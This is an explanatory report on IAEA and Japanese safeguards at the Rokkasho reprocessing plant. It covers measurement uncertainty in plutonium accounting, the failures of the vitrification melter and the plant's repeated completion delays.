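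JNFL's light-beam sensors along the tubes check that jugs take the right route and don't get stuck. The inspectors time the jugs with their own detectors at strategic points. At 20 meters a second, an illustrative 300-meter journey should take 15 seconds, and swapping the jug on the way would almost certainly make it longer. The inspectors' detectors also distinguish jugs going to their laboratory from those going to JNFL's, and the tracking system checks that each sampling point is still connected to the bench that JNFL declared.

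Tracking protects a sample only once it is in the jug. JNFL and the inspectors use the same benches, so if a bench draws solution that doesn't represent the rest of the tank, both laboratories could measure the same wrong concentration. Ehinger and Johnson recommend that designers of future plants re-examine how sampling systems affect the samples, including through evaporation, and how vulnerable the systems are to tampering.

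Inspectors are also interested in how JNFL reaches its own results, because a declaration is easier to judge when they know how the laboratory controls its quality and what errors to expect. *Technical Review of Operator's Destructive Analyses at the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2014), an IAEA symposium paper, reports that JNFL's laboratory analyzes thousands of samples from different parts of the process. The review was meant to make JNFL's measurement system more transparent.

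### Following neptunium

Once spent fuel was in the plant, inspectors could also begin to track neptunium. JNFL declares a flow sheet showing where the neptunium should go, including how much should end up in the waste, and inspectors check it against samples from the process.

This works because neptunium's route depends on conditions such as acidity and on the chemicals JNFL adds during separation. An undeclared change to the process could send it into a different stream even if the plutonium figures still looked normal.

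During the active test, JNFL was running the process on spent fuel for the first time, so its flow sheet was partly a prediction. If neptunium turned up in the wrong place, inspectors would have had to consider whether JNFL had departed from the declared process or had simply predicted the chemistry badly. Johnson and Ehinger suggest that inspectors could check other elements the same way, but inspectors were using only neptunium in 2010.

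### Calibrating the instruments on real plutonium

The best published figures on accuracy are for instruments that don't detect radiation. Ehinger and Johnson report that the gauges on the 12 most important vessels achieved a volume uncertainty of ±0.05 percent during commissioning. If a tank held 40 kg of plutonium, that would correspond to 20 grams, before adding the uncertainty in the concentration. The scale for MOX canisters is accurate to better than ±0.042 percent.

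Inspectors calibrated the glove-box detectors against the known amounts of plutonium that JNFL had put in. JNFL tested its powder-making ovens at the same time. In *Results of Active Test of Uranium-Plutonium Co-denitration Facility at Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*, JNFL staff concluded that the measuring instruments in this part of the plant had performed as expected and were effective for accounting and safeguards.

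That conclusion is encouraging, but it is JNFL's judgment of its own plant. Ehinger and Johnson were better placed to give an outside view, but they include no accuracy figures for the neutron systems in the glove boxes or for the instrument that measures the canisters. Without those figures, it is hard to tell what level of performance "as expected" meant.

Inspectors were now measuring large amounts of plutonium and no longer working with small test sources. JNFL had stored 3,283 kg of MOX powder by November 2007, according to Nuke Info Tokyo's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant*. About half of the powder was plutonium oxide, so it contained roughly 1.4 tonnes of plutonium, or around 180 significant quantities.

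The type of fuel mattered as well as the quantity. Curium-244 builds up mainly in heavily used fuel, and half of it decays in about 18 years. The lightly used, long-cooled fuel in step 1 must have contained very little, so it was a poor test of the instruments that rely on curium to measure waste. Later steps with more heavily used fuel would have given those instruments a stronger signal.

There is less doubt about the front of the plant. In *Active test of head-end facility at Rokkasho reprocessing plant*, JNFL staff reported that uranium and plutonium concentrations in the dissolved fuel were as expected through the first three steps. This makes a large error in the fuel data unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the inspectors' measurements were precise enough to detect a small loss.

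### Monitoring a plant that kept stopping

Inspectors can learn what a normal week looks like in routine operation, but the active test had few normal weeks. JNFL cut up about 3 tonnes of spent fuel in the first six weeks of shearing in step 2, later cut up more than that on some days, and stopped for over four months in 2007.

The stops made it easier for inspectors to take the inventory, because the liquid wasn't moving. The inventory is harder to estimate just before and after a stop, because the amount of plutonium in the columns and pipes depends on how the plant is running. A formula that works in steady operation may be wrong while JNFL is filling or emptying the equipment. If an accounting period ends during a start-up, the material balance could show a discrepancy even if nothing has left the plant.

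Solution can also move back to an earlier step. An operator may send a batch back if it doesn't meet specifications, and the inspectors' laboratory returns its waste to the process. Software that expects each transfer to go to the next vessel has to recognize these cases. Ehinger and Johnson want future plants to minimize recycling and make any that remains easier for inspectors to see.

False alarms were more likely during commissioning because JNFL was still learning how to run the equipment. If it changed the way it emptied a tank, the operation might no longer match the monitoring software's reference pattern and could set off an alarm, even if the change was legitimate. Inspectors could update the pattern, but if they made it too loose, they might miss a real diversion. The IAEA had already concluded from its experience at Tokai that operators need standard procedures so that software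 can recognize departures from them.

Near-real-time accountancy has a similar weakness in a new plant. Inspectors needed to know the size of JNFL's normal measurement errors to judge whether a difference was suspicious, and JNFL could establish some of those errors only by running the plant. At Tokai, the lack of reliable error estimates from the operator was a major problem. Inspectors there also regularly had to interpret and follow up the software's results.

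Neither of the papers by Ehinger and Johnson gives the number of alarms at Rokkasho or reports a suspected diversion during the tests. The papers are about design lessons and don't describe the results of individual inspections, so these omissions don't prove that everything went smoothly. The system probably produced at least some false alarms during this period.

Ehinger and Johnson consider well-trained inspectors in the plant the most valuable resource, despite all the equipment. Inspectors at the small German plant in Karlsruhe could see what was happening in a tank by glancing at a paper chart, but at a modern plant they have to search a database. Someone who knows the process is more likely to notice that a reading makes no sense.

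The IAEA does not appear to have published how many person-days it spent at Rokkasho during the tests. Its staffing at Tokai gives some idea of what inspecting a running plant requires. It kept one inspector there on each of three daily shifts and brought in more for the monthly inventory. Shirley Johnson, a former IAEA inspector, told Cohen, in *Safeguards for Reprocessing*, that Rokkasho's central data system would replace four or five inspectors when the plant was in full operation. She also said the Japanese government paid about 60 percent of the safeguards project's cost.

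The equipment also creates work. Inspectors spent a lot of time reviewing images from the plant's roughly 70 cameras, even with software to help them, and unattended instruments need maintenance. Japan's own inspectors add to the total effort. According to the Nuclear Material Control Center, they accompany the IAEA's inspectors and carry out essentially the same activities so that Japan and the IAEA can each reach an independent conclusion.

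### The integrated approach of June 2008

On 4 June 2008, the IAEA approved an "integrated safeguards approach" for Rokkasho. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA considers what it knows about a whole country when it decides how to inspect each plant. Japan's Additional Protocol, an agreement that took effect in 1999, gave the IAEA more information and wider access. By 2004, the IAEA had reached the conclusion about Japan that was required before integrated safeguards could begin there.

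The reasoning is that a country usually needs secret facilities to turn diverted nuclear material into a weapon. If the IAEA is confident that there are none, it can inspect some declared facilities less often and replace some scheduled inspections with unpredictable ones. Japan's support program for the IAEA was still working on randomly scheduled inspections in November 2008.

This probably helps less at a reprocessing plant than at an ordinary reactor. Rokkasho already separates the plutonium, so someone who diverted it would need fewer steps to make a weapon, and inspectors would have less time to react. The plant could accommodate short-notice visits, but its sampling system made it hard to take samples without warning.

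The IAEA does not appear to have published the details of the integrated approach, so it is unclear how much inspection work it saved or which checks it changed. Any effect on the active test would have been limited, because JNFL had already processed most of the planned fuel when the IAEA approved the approach, and the spent-fuel runs ended that year. Inspectors have yet to use it in a plant that is processing fuel at full scale.

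## How much plutonium could the accounts have missed?

Written as an equation, the material balance is:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Waste and radioactive decay count with the shipments, because they also take plutonium off the books.

Japan publishes yearly balances for Rokkasho. Those for the active test are in the Cabinet Office, MEXT and METI's *The Current Situation of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2007) and in the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's 2008 and 2009 editions of the same report. (MEXT and METI are the science and industry ministries.)

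| Plutonium, kg | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory | 0 | 737 | 2,610 |
| Separated during the year | 738 | 1,880 | 997 |
| Waste and decay | 1.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Unaccounted for | No figure | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Closing inventory | 737 | 2,612 | 3,604 |
| Part of closing inventory still in process | 640 | 865 | 276 |

In 2007 and 2008, JNFL found slightly less plutonium than its books showed. The two shortfalls total 1.8 kg, less than a quarter of a significant quantity. The 2006 table has a dash instead of a figure for material unaccounted for. Other lines in the same table show a zero, so the dash probably means JNFL had not calculated a result.

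The tables don't give the uncertainty of these figures, which makes the numbers less reassuring than they look. Evaluators judge a balance against the uncertainty of the measurements behind it, as described in the Joint Research Centre's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). A shortfall of 1.3 kg is larger than the uncertainty if the measurements are good to 1 kg, but well within it if they are good only to 20 kg.

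### Random error and bias

Some measurement errors are random. A laboratory might get a slightly high plutonium concentration for one batch and a slightly low one for the next, and over many batches these errors partly cancel.

A bias shifts every measurement in the same direction. Suppose a faulty calibration makes each batch in the input tank look 0.1 percent larger than it is. At full capacity, the accounts would gain more than 6 kg a year of plutonium that never existed, and it would look as if someone had removed it. If the tank read 0.1 percent low, the same error could hide a real removal of that size. Taking more measurements with the same tank wouldn't correct the error in either case.

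Japan's older plant at Tokai shows how large a persistent difference can become. Dawn reported in January 2003 that the plant had extracted 6,890 kg of plutonium since 1977, 206 kg less than the estimated amount in the fuel. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes how Japan revised its explanation a few months later, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the hulls, which left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman, a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, doubted that anyone could know these amounts so precisely. Some of the 206 kg may never have existed, because the amount in the fuel was only an estimate, but purely random errors would mostly have cancelled over 25 years.

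### The smallest loss a balance can reveal

Inspectors have to decide how large a shortfall should trigger an alarm. If the errors follow a bell curve and no plutonium is missing, a threshold of 1.645 standard deviations will give a false alarm 5 percent of the time.

A real loss of exactly that size would trigger the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to shrink the apparent loss as to enlarge it. To be caught 95 percent of the time, a loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger. The two margins add up to 3.29 standard deviations, the smallest loss that a balance can reliably reveal at these rates.

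The standard deviation depends on how much plutonium the plant handles. According to Lyman, the IAEA in 1990 expected an uncertainty of 1 percent for a balance at a reprocessing plant, and still did in 2001. *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, 25 years behind schedule, delayed again*, by Takubo and von Hippel, cites a figure from Japan's electric utilities of 6.6 tonnes for the plant's annual plutonium output at full capacity, slightly above the 6.4 tonnes that JNFL's current plan implies.

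| Balance | Plutonium | One standard deviation (1%) | Smallest loss caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year at full capacity | 6,600 kg | 66 kg | 217 kg (27 significant quantities) |
| The whole active test, 2006 to 2008 | 3,615 kg | 36 kg | 119 kg (15 significant quantities) |
| 2007 alone | 1,880 kg | 19 kg | 62 kg (8 significant quantities) |

On these assumptions, the accounts could have missed more than 100 kg of plutonium over the whole test. Treating the test as one balance is a simplification, because JNFL and the inspectors also closed balances during it.

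A loss below the limit can still set off an alarm, but is unlikely to if it is small. If somebody took 8 kg in a year of full operation, the annual balance would raise an alarm about 6 percent of the time, barely more often than if nobody had taken anything. Catching 8 kg reliably would require reducing the balance's standard deviation from 1 percent to about 0.04 percent. Even in Rokkasho's best-instrumented tanks, the volume measurement alone was uncertain by 0.05 percent.

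The published results suggest that 1 percent may be too pessimistic for Rokkasho. With errors that large, chance would produce two results as close to zero as those for 2007 and 2008 only about once in 450 tries. JNFL's measurement errors may have been much smaller than the IAEA's general figure. Or the published balance may cover only the part of the plant that is easier to measure, since the table starts at separation and purification and may leave out errors from the dissolver and the input tank.

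The published figures have other weaknesses. JNFL later corrected its figure for the stock at the end of 2007 from 2,612 to 2,610 kg, a bigger change than the 1.3 kg it had reported as unaccounted for that year. The figures are also Japan's own, and an operator hiding a diversion could falsify the records so that they balanced. The IAEA does not appear to have published a comparison of its measurements with JNFL's for the active test.

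### What more frequent balances can do

A sudden removal is easier to detect when JNFL closes the accounts more often. At the plant's maximum pace, about 400 kg of plutonium would pass through in the roughly ten days between inventory checks. One percent of that is 4 kg, so a balance over that period could reliably reveal a sudden loss of about 13 kg, compared with 217 kg for the annual balance. Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated in 1990 that weekly balances could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity at a large plant.

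This counts only the error in what flows through the plant. The opening and closing inventories also have errors, which don't shrink when the period gets shorter. At the end of 2007, JNFL had 865 kg of plutonium in process. If it measured that amount at both ends of a ten-day period with independent errors of 1 percent, the inventories alone would contribute a standard deviation of 12 kg, and the smallest loss it could reliably detect would rise to around 40 kg. In practice the errors might partly cancel, because JNFL would use the same instruments both times.

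Lyman also pointed out that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so it can't be done every week. Frequent balances therefore have to rely on measurements of material still in the process, and he doubted that the measurements were good enough.

Slow removal is harder to detect. Processing a year's worth of fuel at the maximum pace would take about 17 ten-day periods. Someone who took 8 kg over the year would need to take less than half a kilogram in each period, far below the 4 kg standard deviation. Inspectors can add up successive balances to look for a trend. This works reasonably well if the errors are random, because they partly cancel, and the combined standard deviation after 17 periods would be about 16 kg. If the 1 percent error is a constant bias, it adds up to 66 kg, the same as in the annual balance, however often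 JNFL draws up a balance.

Inspectors can try to correct for a bias once they know its size. But if they estimate the bias from the plant's own past results, a removal of plutonium that began early enough would look like part of it.

### Why the start-up period is worse

At the end of 2006, after nine months of testing, 640 of the 737 kg of plutonium at the plant was still in process, where it is hardest to measure. Only the other 97 kg was in containers that inspectors could weigh and count. By the end of 2008, the share in process had fallen from 87 percent to 8 percent, which made the closing inventory much easier to verify.

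New equipment also retains some plutonium the first time it is filled. Solution stays behind in pipes and evaporators, and powder sticks to surfaces and collects in corners. The accounts record this plutonium as received, but the instruments may not detect it when JNFL takes the inventory, so it can appear to be missing. Later batches will probably leave less behind, so the early balances are a poor guide to what is normal.

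Inspectors had seen this happen at a plant in Tokai that makes MOX fuel. Soon after it opened in 1988, the operator noticed that an unusual amount of plutonium was staying in the equipment. By 1994, 69 kg was unaccounted for. The plutonium had collected as dust in 17 glove boxes. WISE quoted a spokesman for the operator as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line".

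The operator could measure the dust in place, but only with an uncertainty of about 15 percent. Even if dust accounted for all 69 kg, that left an uncertainty of about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. Lyman writes that the IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the glove boxes and measure the plutonium directly, and that the operator resisted until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public. The operator then spent $100 million cleaning out and replacing glove boxes, and in November 1996 announced that it had reduced the discrepancy to less than 10 kg. The plutonium had apparently been in the building all along, but it took years to show this.

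The instruments are also less proven at start-up. JNFL had calibrated its tanks without plutonium in them, and its formulas for the columns and evaporators came from scale models. An error in the calibration or the formulas could bias every balance from the first onward.

Inspectors also have few earlier balances for estimating how much the results normally vary. An estimate of the standard deviation would typically be off by about a third with five past balances, and by about a tenth with fifty. These figures assume that conditions stay the same, which they didn't during the active test.

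### The dispute over large plants

Critics had argued against large plants on statistical grounds before construction at Rokkasho began. In his 1990 paper for the Nuclear Control Institute, Miller used the same formula and a 1 percent error to estimate that annual accounts at Rokkasho could miss as much as 246 kg of plutonium. He presumably assumed an output of about 7.5 tonnes a year. He argued that safeguards should meet the IAEA's goal of detecting the loss of 8 kg of separated plutonium within a month, and that accounting at a plant of this size could not.

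The IAEA had in effect already conceded the point by using, for a time, a looser standard for each plant, based on what measurements there could realistically detect. It had dropped that standard from its criteria by 1991. Some people saw this as tightening the rules, but Lyman thought it could also be a way to hide how poorly accounting performed.

Lyman returned to Miller's argument 15 years later, shortly before the active test, and found little improvement. He noted that he had seen no claim in any report that Rokkasho could meet the detection goals, and he took this, along with private communications, as a sign that the IAEA itself was unconvinced. That is fairly weak evidence, since outsiders can't check the private communications. He also objected that the IAEA had to share its on-site laboratory with the operator, but this was apparently wrong, as Johnson and Ehinger say it was shared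 with Japan's inspectors.

He also wanted the IAEA to accept more false alarms to get a better chance of detecting a diversion. This would help little with an annual balance, because the errors are so much larger than an 8 kg loss. If inspectors accepted false alarms 20 percent of the time, they would catch a loss of that size about 24 percent of the time.

The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center raised a similar concern in *Data*, a page on Japan's plutonium stocks in 2004. It pointed out that yearly differences below 8 kg could total more than 8 kg over several years, and that Rokkasho would handle far more plutonium than Tokai. Japan's government replied that inspectors also use seals and surveillance.

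Johnson and Ehinger accept the critics' premise about accounting but argue that process monitoring can make up for the weakness, and their argument has some force. A 1 percent error in the annual total is 66 kg, but to remove that much unnoticed, someone would still need a route out of the plant, and cameras or radiation detectors cover many of the routes. The tank sensors can also detect small removals. Taking 8 kg in equal daily amounts over a year's worth of fuel would require removing about 48 grams a day. From a tank holding 40 kg, that is 0.12 percent of the solution, more than twice the volume uncertainty of the best gauges.

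But only twelve vessels have gauges that good. The leak at Thorp, a large reprocessing plant in England, also shows how long an accumulating loss can go unnoticed. A pipe feeding an accountancy tank leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or 24 significant quantities. The plant's owner had described its near-real-time accountancy as "fully operational" in 2001, yet nobody noticed an anomaly until March 2005, eight months after the leak began. The first clue came from the accounts, while several safety indicators were malfunctioning. European inspectors apparently had independent access to process data and ran their own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that they noticed the loss any earlier.

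Unlike Thorp's owner, someone diverting plutonium would try to hide it. Lyman stresses this point about Rokkasho. The developers of its safeguards named open cooperation with the operator and the state as the main reason for their success, but safeguards have to work when that cooperation fails.

Process monitoring also doesn't remove the need for good measurements. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes accounting as fundamental and cameras and seals as complements to it. If a camera fails or a seal breaks, inspectors ultimately verify the nuclear material itself. They can do this quite precisely for material in cans, but for plutonium in pipes and evaporators they face the same uncertainties as before.

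Johnson and Ehinger give no probability that the combined system would detect the loss of 8 kg. Testers could estimate it in a trial by simulating removals of different sizes and speeds and counting how many the inspectors caught. The IAEA does not appear to have published such a trial for Rokkasho.

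## Why did waste vitrification fail, and what did that mean for inspectors?

By October 2008 JNFL had cut up about 430 tonnes of spent fuel, all that the active test called for. It had also separated the plutonium and made MOX powder. But it could not reliably turn the liquid waste into glass, and it has not cut up any spent fuel since.

### How the melter works

The liquid waste is nitric acid containing the fission products from the fuel. Their radioactivity heats the liquid, which makes it hard to store safely for long, according to JNFL engineer Kanehira's *Development for advanced melter in Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant* (2017).

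JNFL has two melters, A and B. Each is a furnace about three meters wide, long and high, lined with heat-resistant brick. Liquid waste and glass beads flow in at the top. Electrodes pass a current through the molten glass, and its resistance to the current heats it to about 1,200°C. The water boils off, and the waste dries into a crust on top of the melt and gradually becomes part of the glass.

To empty the melter, operators first heat the glass at the bottom by sending current to an electrode there. They then heat the drain nozzle with a coil, and the glass runs into a steel canister. They pour the glass and make repairs by remote control.

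JNFL imported most of the plant's main processes from France but took the melter design from Tokai. The French dry the waste in a separate furnace, then melt it with glass in a metal vessel that lasts six months to a year. According to Nuke Info Tokyo, the Japanese design was chosen because it was easier to scale up, lasted about five years and produced little radioactive material of its own. Rokkasho's melter is five times the size of Tokai's.

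### How metal blocks the drain

The waste contains the platinum-group metals palladium, rhodium and ruthenium. They mix poorly with molten glass and are denser than it, so they sink and collect on the melter's sloping floor. They also conduct electricity better than the glass, so once enough metal has collected, the current flows through it instead of the glass. The glass at the bottom then gets less heat and thickens, so it drains slowly or not at all. Any metal left behind after a pour adds to what the next batch leaves, so the problem tends to get worse.

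Operators can slow the sinking by keeping the bottom of the melter cool between pours, because the metal sinks more slowly through thick glass. But they have to reheat it before each pour, and the deposit makes that harder.

An unstable crust keeps some of the waste from mixing with the glass. That waste forms a runny liquid, which can drain first and stick around the nozzle.

JNFL had some warning, because metal had already blocked the drain at Tokai. JAEA, the national agency that runs Tokai, traces the build-up there to the melter's floor, which was shaped like an upside-down pyramid. The agency still had trouble with the build-up in 2021, when it stopped after making 13 of a planned 60 canisters, according to JAEA's *ガラス固化技術開発施設（TVF）における固化処理状況について* (2022).

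### The failures of 2007 and 2008

JNFL poured its first radioactive glass on 5 November 2007. At the time it expected the whole plant to open in February 2008, as World Nuclear News' *Vitrification line tested for Japanese waste* (2007) reported.

| Run with real waste | Melter | Output | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November to December 2007 | A | About 60 canisters | Metal build-up slowed the drain | Nuke Info Tokyo |
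| 2 July 2008 | A | None | Nozzle blocked on the first day | Nuke Info Tokyo |
| From 10 October 2008 | A | About 15 batches, then 5 with sludge | Metal build-up, then a bent stirring rod | JNFL |
| December 2012 to January 2013 | B | 30 canisters | Finished | JNFL |
| May 2013 | A | 25 canisters | Finished | JNFL |

By the end of the first run, glass was taking three times as long as normal to drain. The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency wanted more detail on how JNFL would keep the melter stable. In June 2008, JNFL said it would adjust the composition of the waste, feed it in faster and control the heating more carefully. If metal built up, operators would "wash" the melter by running it for a while without radioactive waste. If that failed, they would stir the bottom with a metal rod, which was not part of the original design.

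On 2 July the glass stopped flowing almost as soon as it began to pour. JNFL concluded that the nozzle had been too cold, so the glass thickened, came out crooked, touched a deposit on the heating coil and blocked the outlet. For the next run JNFL gave the coil more power, monitored the nozzle's temperature and watched the pour with a camera.

In the October run, JNFL poured about 15 batches before it needed to wash the melter, and the washing worked. On 23 October it began adding sludge, the residue that had not dissolved with the fuel. The melter then needed washing after only five batches, and neither washing nor stirring helped enough. This was more serious than the blocked nozzle, because a working plant has to dispose of the sludge too.

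Then the stirring rod stuck. JNFL removed a heater to get a camera in, and on 10 December it confirmed that the rod had bent. The Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC) described the bend as almost a right angle in *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant Leak of 150 Liters HLW in Vitrification Facility* (2009). On 22 December JNFL found a broken ceiling brick.

CNIC suspected that JNFL had damaged the brick while removing the rod. JNFL later blamed a ceiling heater, which it had let cool too quickly. According to slides that opponents of the plant presented in August 2026, JNFL accepts that other bricks could break but says it can safely run the melter as it is.

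The rod was now highly radioactive, and Cole, Miura and Ino explain that the cell had not been planned with room for repair tools, so workers had to dismantle and dispose of them promptly.

### The leak of January 2009

While melter A was out of service, JNFL put covers on two pipes that normally supplied it with waste. On 9 January 2009, waste began to leak from one of the pipes. In February, JNFL told the Japan Atomic Energy Commission that about 150 liters had leaked by 21 January, when it tightened the covers.

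A small flow of air normally keeps the feed pipe clear. The flow had risen from 20 to about 65 liters an hour, enough to push waste up the pipe, and JNFL could not determine why. JNFL had not expected liquid to reach the covers, so it had reused metal gaskets that did not seal properly.

The level in the feed tank had been falling since 9 January, but JNFL noticed only on 12 January because the reading always fluctuated. When liquid began to collect in a tray below the pipes on 15 January, JNFL thought it was water from a seal. An alarm went off repeatedly from 17 January. Staff checked with a camera, judged that there was too little liquid to set it off, and treated the alarm as a gauge fault. They recognized the leak on 21 January, after analyzing the liquid.

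JNFL recovered only 16 liters and said the rest had evaporated in the hot cell. On 1 February it found waste dripping from the same place again.

This was a safety incident, but inspectors who monitor tanks also look for liquid that leaves one vessel without reaching the next. JNFL put the early leak at about 12 milliliters a minute, or 17 liters a day. Software that compared the tank's losses with what the melter received might have caught it sooner, since the melter was receiving nothing. The leak shows how easily staff can explain away a real loss when their instruments often give odd readings. It isn't evidence that safeguards failed, because JNFL did not say whether the inspectors' system covered this tank.

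JNFL then told operators to follow long-term trends in tanks of concentrated waste and plutonium solution, as well as recording the levels periodically. It also told them to analyze any liquid in the trays after an alarm, even if they suspected a faulty gauge, unless they could check it another way.

### The mock-up trials and the runs of 2012 and 2013

JNFL planned to reheat the melter, remove the fallen brick and test a full-scale mock-up. It hoped to resume the plant's tests by July 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed again*. JNFL retrieved the brick, as CNIC's *Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant Fallen brick retrieved at last!* reported, but the plant's tests did not resume until 2012.

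In a mock-up, engineers can use simulated waste, which behaves like real waste but doesn't contaminate the equipment. Kanehira writes that JNFL used the results to modify some equipment and improve how it ran the melters. Operators now control the temperature tightly, wash the melter regularly with simulated waste and put an additive in the real waste to prevent the runny liquid from forming. But JNFL kept the basic design, including the pyramid-shaped floor where the metal collects.

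A furnace malfunction interrupted the preparations in January 2012, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) reported in *Another malfunction at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant* (2012). The cause was unknown at the time. Mihama no Kai (美浜の会, 2025), an Osaka group that opposes the plant, attributes the malfunction to pieces of brick that blocked melter B's nozzle. The group says what looked like a piece of brick clogged the same nozzle again that December.

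JNFL restarted the tests in May 2012 and finished the last vitrification run in May 2013. World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho steps forward* treated the result as proof that both lines worked. In July JNFL told the regulator that it had finished every test required before the official inspection, and asked for that inspection to proceed.

### Whether the fix has lasted

The plant is meant to produce 1,000 canisters a year. In the 2012 and 2013 runs, JNFL made 55 canisters from real waste, about 20 days of output at that rate. JNFL puts the figure at 80, which presumably includes glass from washing or simulated waste. In April 2026 it still said the runs had confirmed that the melters worked without problems, including at the required capacity.

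JNFL's own measurements give some reason for doubt. 美浜の会 points out that during the run in melter A, the bottom took longer to heat and its electrical resistance fell. Washing did not return either measurement to its earlier level. Both changes would be expected if metal was still collecting on the floor. The melter could operate this way for 25 canisters, but it would have to make about 500 a year to supply its half of the planned output.

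JNFL has also developed a new melter with a steeper, cone-shaped floor and an extra way of heating the bottom. A full-scale prototype ran for 40 batches without washing, a marked improvement on the existing design, but it used simulated waste, which gave off no radioactive heat. Campaigners pointed out in questions to the NRA that this heat warms the bottom of the melter and helps metal settle, so real waste would be a harder test.

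The existing melters have to last until JNFL installs the new ones, around 2029. 美浜の会 estimates that the existing melters would have to make about 195 canisters from newly processed fuel before then. JNFL's provisional plan schedules no reprocessing between April and September 2029, which would leave time for the replacement. The evidence for the fix comes from short runs, and nobody has shown that it works for a full year.

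### Why the melter held up the whole plant

The front of the plant kept running for a time after the melter failed. JNFL cut up roughly 110 more tonnes of fuel in 2008 and stored the liquid waste in tanks. It stopped cutting fuel in October because it had reached the amount planned for the test.

Despite good results from separation and MOX conversion, JNFL could not start commercial operation because stable glass production was one of the government's conditions for accepting the active test, according to Nuke Info Tokyo.

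Another, practical reason was that every tonne of fuel produces more liquid waste, and as long as it stays liquid, JNFL has to cool it and clear away the hydrogen it gives off. If the cooling or ventilation fails, the waste can become dangerous. At the end of March 2026, JNFL had 229 cubic meters in storage, according to the campaigners' questions to the NRA. In theory, two melters working at the required 70 liters an hour could process that in about ten weeks.

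The NRA considers the vitrification inspection to have been suspended since 27 December 2007. It never reviewed JNFL's July 2013 report, which predated the company's application under the new safety standards. As late as May 2025, JNFL told Mihama no Kai (美浜の会) that it would use real waste in the official inspection. In December 2025, JNFL argued that the current rules no longer required it to demonstrate the melters' capacity in that inspection. It now plans to check the melters for leaks with simulated waste.

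In July 2026 JNFL said it also intended to start voluntarily vitrifying real waste before completing the plant. The NRA's chairman objected, saying he had not asked for the waste from the active test to be processed. On 7 September the NRA told JNFL to keep working out how such a run would fit the rules. JNFL could therefore formally complete the plant before showing that the melters can keep up with the rest of it.

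### What changed for the inspectors

The IAEA can end safeguards on waste once nobody could practicably recover the plutonium in it. Vitrification makes that easier to show because it spreads a small amount of plutonium through a highly radioactive block of glass in a welded canister. Liquid waste is easier to process again because its plutonium is already dissolved in nitric acid, as it is when it enters the separation columns.

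Much of the waste is still liquid, which is well documented. Safeguards probably still apply to it, but this is an inference, because the IAEA does not appear to have published its decisions on Rokkasho's liquid or glass waste.

The waste probably contains little plutonium. Japan's published balances for 2006 to 2008 attribute a combined 8.2 kg to waste and radioactive decay, roughly one significant quantity. Even if the remaining liquid held all of it, the average would be only 36 milligrams per liter, and someone would have to process nearly the whole stock to recover 8 kg. However, the balances may leave out plutonium in the sludge because they start at separation.

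Waste also matters because an operator can use it to explain a shortfall. At Tokai, Japan attributed 106 kg of missing plutonium to liquid waste. Inspectors can test such a claim by taking another sample while the waste is liquid, but this is much harder once it has been turned into glass. Because of the delay at Rokkasho, inspectors still have to monitor the tanks, but they can also still check the plutonium that JNFL wrote off as waste.

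JNFL finished cutting up spent fuel in October 2008, and the plant separated no plutonium in 2009, according to IPFM's *Rokkasho plant extracted no plutonium in 2009* (2010).

These effects on the instruments are inferred from how they work. While the plant had no fuel to process, the detectors at the shearing machine had no new assemblies to follow, and the neutron counters for hulls had nothing new to measure. Pressure gauges on tanks that still held liquid could take readings, but these did not reflect normal operation. The detectors that check the glass had some real canisters to measure until May 2013. All of these instruments needed upkeep during the wait, but inspectors had fewer chances to notice a fault by comparing readings as a batch moved through the plant.

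Problems with the melter also delayed the plant's completion. On 30 January 2009 JNFL moved the completion date from February to August, citing the leak and the damaged brick. The later regulatory delays had other causes.

It follows, though no published inspection results confirm it, that the melter also delayed the first full-scale test of the safeguards system.

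## Why has full operation been postponed so many times?

JNFL has postponed full operation for two main reasons. Before 2011, the plant's equipment kept failing. Since 2013, JNFL has struggled to show the NRA that the plant meets the safety standards Japan adopted after Fukushima. JNFL has not cited safeguards as a reason, but the delays left inspectors monitoring a plant that was always supposed to be close to completion.

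### The record since 1993

JAIF, a nuclear industry association, counted 27 changes to the completion date up to August 2024. IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) gives the same number, and the changes since 2015 are consistent with it. IPFM called the 2015 change the 22nd. JNFL gave up the target set that year two years later and had a new one by 2020. It changed its plans twice in 2022, telling Aomori Prefecture on 7 September that it would revise the date and announcing the new one on 26 December, as World Nuclear News' *Rokkasho reprocessing plant completion delayed again* reported. The August 2024 change brings the total to 27.

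| When JNFL set the target | Target for completion | Longest wait still ahead | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 1997 | About 4 years | Original plan | Jiji Press |
| 30 January 2009 | August 2009 | 7 months | Waste leak and damaged melter brick | JNFL |
| 2015 | September 2018 | About 3 years | Safety review | IPFM |
| 2017 | Later than September 2018 | Unclear | Safety review | IPFM |
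| 2020 | 2022 | About 2 years | Safety review | Takubo and von Hippel |
| 26 December 2022 | April to September 2024 | 21 months | Safety review and construction work | World Nuclear News |
| 29 August 2024 | By the end of March 2027 | 31 months | Safety review, including the earthquake design | IPFM |

For 2015, 2017 and 2020, the cause given here comes from Jiji Press' general explanation of the delays after Fukushima. JNFL may have cited more specific reasons at the time.

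In 1993, completion was expected in about four years. In August 2024, it was still up to two years and seven months away, only about a year and a half closer than it had been 31 years earlier. The expected completion date had slipped by more than eleven months per year on average. At that rate, the plant would take more than 50 more years to finish. JNFL has a finite list of steps left, so this is not a forecast, but it shows that the official date has been a poor guide to when the plant would be ready.

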